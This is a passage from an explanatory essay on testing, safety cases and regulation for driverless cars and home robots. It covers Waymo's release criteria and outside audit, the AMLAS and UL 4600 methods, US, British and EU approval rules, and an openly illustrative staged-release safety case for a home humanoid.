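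When danger is rare, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one household task in 1,000 turns dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of those but also interrupts 2% of the safe ones. In 1,000 tasks, it would raise about 20 false alarms and one real one. A family whose robot does ten tasks a day would see a needless stop about every five days and might well switch the monitor off.

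An alarm also helps only if the robot can respond in a better way than continuing its task. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this by returning a robot and its policy to the same saved state and comparing the outcomes of different responses. This would be a good way to test whether a robot carrying hot oil should stop, back away or put the pan down.

### Hazards nobody thought of

The main objection to scenario testing is that testers can test only the hazards they think of. Waymo's own figures support this objection. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over on the road. Waymo's scenario library had no match for 106 of them (25%), even though the company had been testing cars for more than ten years. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way.

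Waymo's engineers rely less on imagination by systematically combining types of road user, starting positions and manoeuvres, which produces scenes that nobody would have thought to write down. They can't test every combination, since covering every appearance of every object might make the set hundreds or thousands of times larger. Jindal and colleagues' hospital reports also help, because each describes something that injured someone. But people have had little exposure to humanoids, so the reports can't include many of the dangers peculiar to these robots.

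Engineers can also let software search for failures. In one crash that TeraSim found, a car cut in front of the Autoware car, which stopped completely and then pulled away so slowly that another car hit it from behind. A tester might have written either half of that scene but would have been less likely to combine them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's work on similar automatic searches for weaknesses in robot models. However, a search can only use what its simulator contains. If the simulated home has no plastic bags, the search cannot reveal that the robot leaves them in cots.

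Testers can estimate how much their scenario library is missing by repeating Waymo's review. After adding the 106 missing scenes, they would collect a new batch of events from supervised operation and again count those that the library doesn't cover. If 20 of 400 were missing, the library would lack about 5% of such events. If none were missing, they could say with 95% confidence that the share was below about 0.75%, at least for places like those where they collected the events. A home-robot maker could do the same with every intervention during supervised trials, and it should include homes with small children, which are likely to produce the most unexpected events.

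## Safety cases and legal approval before release

Before a company releases a robot, somebody has to decide whether its force measurements, trial records and simulated hazards show that it is safe enough. A safety case is a written argument for that decision, with the evidence attached, so that other people can check the reasoning. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the explosions and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

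### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

Suppose the maker of a laundry robot claims that its gripper cannot seriously injure a hand in the basket. The argument is that a separate circuit limits the gripper's force, whatever the learned policy commands. The evidence is force measurements and tests in which engineers deliberately broke the circuit.

A sceptical reader may still wonder whether the engineers used an instrument the size of an adult's finger, or whether the gripper might be holding a metal coat hanger that concentrates the force. Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters because any one of them, if unanswered, could defeat the claim. The maker can run more tests, narrow the claim by banning metal hangers, or record the doubt as a remaining risk and explain why that risk is small enough to accept.

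The best-known standard for the safety cases of autonomous machines is UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that first appeared in 2020. It lists the subjects a case must cover, including charging, towing and maintenance, and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate. According to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), the standard defines "acceptable" as whatever suffices to reach the level of risk chosen in the safety case itself. A company could therefore follow UL 4600 carefully and still choose a level of risk that is too high.

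### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe how the company builds its safety case. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that society would accept the risk left after all precautions. They divide the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the car's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, and operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into the car.

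For each group, Waymo sets acceptance criteria and then checks that they leave no large gap. For instance, the collision-avoidance tests described earlier cover only conflicts that other road users start, and only a car with no faults, so other criteria have to cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts and cars with a failed sensor. Favarò and colleagues also check whether the criteria together would justify the top claim, and whether each piece of evidence is sound and broad enough. The paper explains this method but doesn't include the safety case, so outsiders cannot repeat the check.

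In 2025 the company published the criteria it uses to approve each release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
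| Collision avoidance | Performance against a model driver when others cause the danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and needless slowing |
| Rules of the road | Test scores, and violations per mile or successes per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
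| High-severity events | Performance in the most dangerous scenarios, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each reported bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Known risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the power to suspend the service |

The expert in charge of each method reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board can attach conditions, such as a gradual rollout, a cap on total mileage or fewer miles in an unfamiliar city. It weighs the twelve results together, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has sometimes blocked a release.

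Everyone in this chain works for Waymo, and the paper omits the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. That is reasonable for common standards, but Waymo could still publish its own targets. A school district can learn from the paper that Waymo may count successes per encounter with a stopped school bus, but not whether the company would accept one illegal pass in 500 encounters or only one in 50,000.

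The school-bus fault gives some idea of how well the method works. Waymo says it applies this analysis before safety-relevant updates, so the August 2025 release presumably met its criteria despite the fault. The rules-of-the-road criterion should have stopped that release. Waymo's monitoring picked up a violation in September, as the field-safety criterion intends, but by then the cars were passing school buses illegally. A company that relies on monitoring to correct its predictions has to limit how many people are exposed if a prediction is wrong.

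### What the outside auditors examined

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims and choosing evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. They found that the programme met the international standard ISO 15026-2 and guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium. For remote assistance, they examined training, watched operations for several days, and compared what they found with AVSC guidance.

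The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has an orderly procedure and that its staff use it, but an audit of procedures doesn't establish that the targets are strict enough or that a particular release meets them. In the same month, Waymo was replacing the faulty software that handled encounters with school buses. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) concedes that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready, which limits what any auditor can compare Waymo's procedure with.

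### AMLAS for learned components

UL 4600 covers a whole machine. For a learned component inside it, the University of York offers a more detailed method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out along with reusable patterns for the argument. It has six stages, which would go roughly as follows for software that detects people near a home robot:

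1. Engineers work out what the whole robot needs from the detector, such as noticing anyone within 2 metres.
2. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as a maximum rate of missed people, including people lying down or partly hidden.
3. They collect training and test images, and show that these include enough crawling children, dark rooms and blankets.
4. They train the model and record why they chose its design.
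5. They test it on images that the developers have not used.
6. They install it in the robot and check that it still works with the real cameras, computer and lighting.

Each stage adds its own claims, evidence and doubts to the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the whole method for a system that brakes for pedestrians, and notes that AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence. The system is a demonstrator that ran in a simulator under a narrow set of conditions, so the paper shows that engineers can complete the process, but not that the process keeps people safe on a street.

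AMLAS fits a detector better than it fits a robot policy. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as based on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. This suits a detector because a picture either has a child in it or doesn't. A policy that folds shirts has many acceptable ways to do so, and each movement changes what it sees next. Policies that improve through practice, such as π*0.6, depart further from the method's assumptions. For now, a maker could use AMLAS for the software that detects people, and rely on that software and simpler protections to restrain the policy.

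### Can a safety case fool its own authors?

People who write a safety case usually want the product to pass. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has warned that they tend to look for evidence in its favour, often after the design is finished. The Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, had a safety case. An official review found the safety case full of errors and concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

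Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this danger. At Waymo, the safety experts who write the case are independent of those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are sensible, but all these people work for Waymo. A company could go further by paying outsiders to find defeaters and by publishing the ones it has not answered.

### Is a better average enough?

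In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen object to judging a driverless car only by whether it causes less harm overall than human drivers. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 90 adults and 10 children a year, and a driverless fleet would kill 30 adults and 20 children. Total deaths would halve, but child deaths would double, and few parents would call the fleet safe.

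Koopman and Widen also argue that a self-driving car shouldn't drive in ways that would count as negligent for a person. A driver who passes a stopped school bus can't excuse it by pointing to 20 years of clean driving. In their view, a company should achieve a good average safety record and also show that it hasn't shifted risk onto vulnerable people, follows accepted engineering standards and fixes dangerous patterns of behaviour.

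Waymo largely agrees. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between averages and individual events false, and include both in their criteria. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), European and United Nations rules for automated cars use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk, but don't make clear how companies should handle anything beyond accident statistics.

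A stronger reply is that keeping a fleet off the road when it is safer on average lets more people die. In the hypothetical city, 50 more people would die each year without the driverless cars, and their lives count even though nobody can name them in advance. This argument is strong for taxis, but it would be a poor reason to leave the danger to children in place, especially if the company could avoid that danger by keeping the cars away from schools until it had a fix.

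The argument that robots can reduce injuries by replacing people is much weaker for home robots than for self-driving taxis. Human drivers are fairly dangerous, but people folding laundry hardly ever hurt anyone, so almost any serious injury a laundry robot causes makes the home more dangerous than before. The exceptions are jobs that already injure people, such as lifting a heavy patient.

### Who approves driverless cars

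California requires a company to get one DMV permit before testing cars with nobody at the wheel and another before offering them to the public. The company must certify, among other things, that the cars can obey traffic law and can't drive themselves outside their approved operating domain. To charge for rides, it also needs separate authorization from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo has this authorization.

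Under US federal law, a manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no agency approves them before sale. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but include no driving test for software. NHTSA steps in after sale, through investigations and recalls. In 2021 Waymo proposed that manufacturers also certify a safety case, as Favarò and colleagues recount, but no federal safety standard requires one.

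Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter. The government must authorise a car before it may legally drive itself, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. A service with nobody in charge of the car also needs a licensed operator. The Act is meant to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. Withholding safety information or giving false information is also a crime under the Act, and this is roughly what Cruise did in California. The full scheme was not yet in force in December 2026. The government has aimed to have it in force in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for pilot passenger services before then.

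### Europe's rules for robots

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses the risks, writes the technical file and declares that the product complies, without outside approval. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need an outside assessment. Two of them concern safety functions that depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

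The scope of this rule is unclear. Makers usually train a robot's person detector at the factory and leave it fixed afterwards, so they could argue that it doesn't evolve. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) reads the rule as including such fixed models, but its reading does not bind a court. The rule also applies only to learned software that performs a safety function, so a policy that chooses every arm movement might not need outside assessment if a conventional circuit handles the protective stop. When a learned safety system is built into a robot, the outside body has to examine only that system.

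The regulation might not cover a home humanoid, because it excludes many household appliances, including Wi-Fi appliances that other laws treat as radio equipment. Its rules are also hard to apply to software updates. Planned updates belong in the original risk assessment, while an unplanned change needs a new assessment if it adds to the danger and calls for significant new protection. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a robot's policy every month, but it can't describe in advance how the robot will move after retraining.

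Companies may also show non-compliant machines at trade fairs and demonstrations if they say that the machines don't comply and aren't for sale. According to the regulation's preamble, such displays present no safety risk. That is harder to accept for a humanoid robot serving drinks to a crowd than for a lathe on a stand.

The EU's AI Act adds further requirements, whose start dates changed in 2026. Its rules for listed high-risk uses of AI now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a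 timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one had been published, on quality management.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, call the result a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general safety requirements for machinery still apply in the meantime. The forklift must therefore be safe, but its maker has no AI-specific duties, such as those on training data quality.

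### Binding duties and voluntary standards

Nobody in the US federal government has to approve a robot before it enters a workplace or a home. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and makers of consumer products must report dangerous defects, but neither duty requires a company to show anyone a safety case first.

| Product and place | Who must approve it before release | Main binding duties |
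|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis, California | The DMV, and the utilities commission for paid rides | Stay within the permit; report crashes |
| Cars, US federal law | Nobody | Meet federal standards; recall unsafe cars |
| Self-driving cars, Britain | The government, once the full scheme starts | Give complete and accurate safety information |
| Machinery, EU, from 20 January 2027 | An outside body for some learned safety functions, otherwise nobody | Assess risks; keep a technical file; declare compliance |
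| Workplace robots, US | Nobody | Protect workers; log and report injuries |
| Home robots, US | Nobody | Report dangerous defects |

UL 4600, AMLAS and the ISO robot standards are voluntary, but they can still matter legally. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard can presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. Customers can also require a standard in a contract, and if somebody is hurt, a court may ask why the company ignored a standard.

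### An illustrative case for a home humanoid

Since no American agency will ask for one, a maker would have to write its safety case for a home humanoid voluntarily. The example below is invented, and all its thresholds are illustrative. The robot has a mass of 30 kilograms, soft padding and a speed limit that its learned policy can't change. The maker claims:

"In the permitted homes, doing the permitted tasks, the robot will seriously injure someone less than once in 10 million hours of operation."

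A fleet of 100,000 robots working two hours a day would run for 73 million hours a year, so the claim allows about seven serious injuries a year. The maker shouldn't be the only one to decide whether that is acceptable.

The robot is permitted only in single-floor homes where every resident is an adult who has agreed to have it there and can step out of its way. If a child visits, the robot must sit down and switch off. The robot may fold laundry and tidy unbreakable objects weighing up to 2 kilograms, but it may not cook, lift people, or carry anything hot or sharp.

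| Hazard | Main protection | Evidence needed (thresholds illustrative) | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls on someone | It sits down when a person comes close | 30,000 hours without a fall; 150 drops onto a crash dummy with no serious injury reading | Does sitting down cause falls? |
| It crushes a hand or neck | A separate circuit limits force | Force and pressure measured at every place that could trap someone; level d for the limiting function | Does a held object concentrate the force? |
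| It drops something hot | A heat sensor in the palm blocks the lift | 3,000 attempts to pick up hot mugs, with no lift | Does a tea towel round the mug hide the heat? |
| It loses its connection | It puts down its load and sits, using only its onboard computer | 3,000 disconnections at random moments, with no fall or unsafe contact | What if a remote operator was moving the arms? |
| An intruder takes control | Remote commands can't override the force and speed limits | Outside specialists try to break in, and the maker fixes what they find | Could one flaw open every robot at once? |

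The safety case needs a different kind of evidence for intruders than for other hazards. Attackers search for the robot's weak points, so 3,000 failed attacks wouldn't put a useful limit on the chance that the next one succeeds. The safety case must instead rely on limiting what a successful intruder could make the robot do.

For falls, the maker can multiply three measurements:

serious injuries per hour = falls per hour × chance that someone is within reach × chance that the fall seriously injures them

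Thirty thousand hours without a fall would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours. Twenty robots working 16 hours a day in a mock home could finish in about three months. The 150 dummy tests would put the chance of serious injury below about one in 50. If recordings from volunteers' homes show that someone is within reach one time in 50, the result is

1/10,000 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 0.4 per 10 million hours

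which uses up 40% of the permitted total and leaves the rest for the other four hazards. But the multiplication assumes that the robot falls no more often when people are near. If it tends to lose its balance while sitting down for someone, the true figure could be many times higher. The fenced tests therefore have to include thousands of sit-downs in front of moving mannequins.

### Three stages of release

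Proving the whole claim directly would take 30 million hours without a serious injury, which no maker can collect before release. The robot would instead move through three stages, again with illustrative thresholds.

| Stage | Entry test | Stop condition | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced work, 20 robots | Force, stopping and deliberate-fault tests passed | A protective function fails to act | A change to how the robot moves restarts the 30,000-hour count |
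| Supervised homes, 200 robots, each with a trained employee in the room | All the evidence in the hazard table, on one software version | Anyone needs medical treatment, or the employee has to prevent a serious injury | Repeat the hazard tests and 3,000 fenced hours, then try ten homes for two weeks |
| Unsupervised homes, at most 1,000 for six months | 30,000 supervised hours without a stop, and an outside review of the case | One serious injury, or two near misses with the same cause | As for supervised homes, then 1% of robots, 10% and all; new tasks go back to supervised homes |

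When a stop condition occurs, every robot running that software sits down until the maker has found the cause and tested a repair. The maker can release urgent security fixes sooner if they don't affect movement. The 3,000 hours of fenced testing would reveal an update that made the robot fall every few hundred hours, but could easily miss one that doubled the rate of a rare fault, so each update still goes to a few homes first.

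The supervised stage would take 75 days at two hours a day. At $40 an hour per employee, wages would cost $1.2 million, the price of 60 NEO robots. Even 30,000 hours without a stop would show only that the robot needs someone to prevent a serious accident less than once in 10,000 hours. The claim is 1,000 times stricter, so the contact, fall and fault tests have to justify the difference. If the outside reviewer isn't persuaded, the robot should stay supervised.

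The limit of 1,000 homes matters because the reviewer could be wrong too. Suppose the robot causes a serious injury every 100,000 hours, a hundred times the claimed rate. That would mean about one serious injury every 50 days in 1,000 homes, but two a day in 100,000 homes.

Homes with a three-year-old are excluded at every stage. Small children sit on the floor, where a falling robot would hit hardest, and nobody can rely on them to step out of its way. Including these homes would require new tests with dummies, new recordings of how often a child is within reach, and another supervised stage.

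### How much should the law require?

Approval before release takes time and money, and the burden is heaviest for small firms. About 98% of European machinery companies are small or medium-sized. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the 2026 changes mostly provided more time. According to the amending law, late standards made the burden heavier than lawmakers had expected.

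Delay can also lead to deaths. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, if an approval process had left people to drive 100 million of those miles instead, there would have been about 20 more serious crashes. Approval can also slow repairs. Waymo took 12 days to replace, across its fleet, the faulty software for responding to school buses, which it could not have done if each update had needed a three-month review.

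Nobody knew Waymo's crash rate until its cars had driven enough miles to measure it, and Cruise also made confident safety claims. The argument for requiring approval before release is strongest where buyers can't judge the danger and other people bear it. A household is unlikely to discover a robot's rare fault, and a visitor the robot falls on didn't choose to buy it. Lawsuits and recalls help only after someone is hurt, and a company hurrying to beat its rivals has a reason to put off tests that might stop the release.

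Ordinary workplace law is probably enough for robots that work behind a fence. The case for a binding outside review is much stronger once a robot works in a home without an employee there to stop it, and by then the maker should already have most of the evidence. Regulators need not review every update after that. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical devices with machine-learning software get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including the tests each change must pass. A robot regulator could do the same and require a new review for any update outside the plan.
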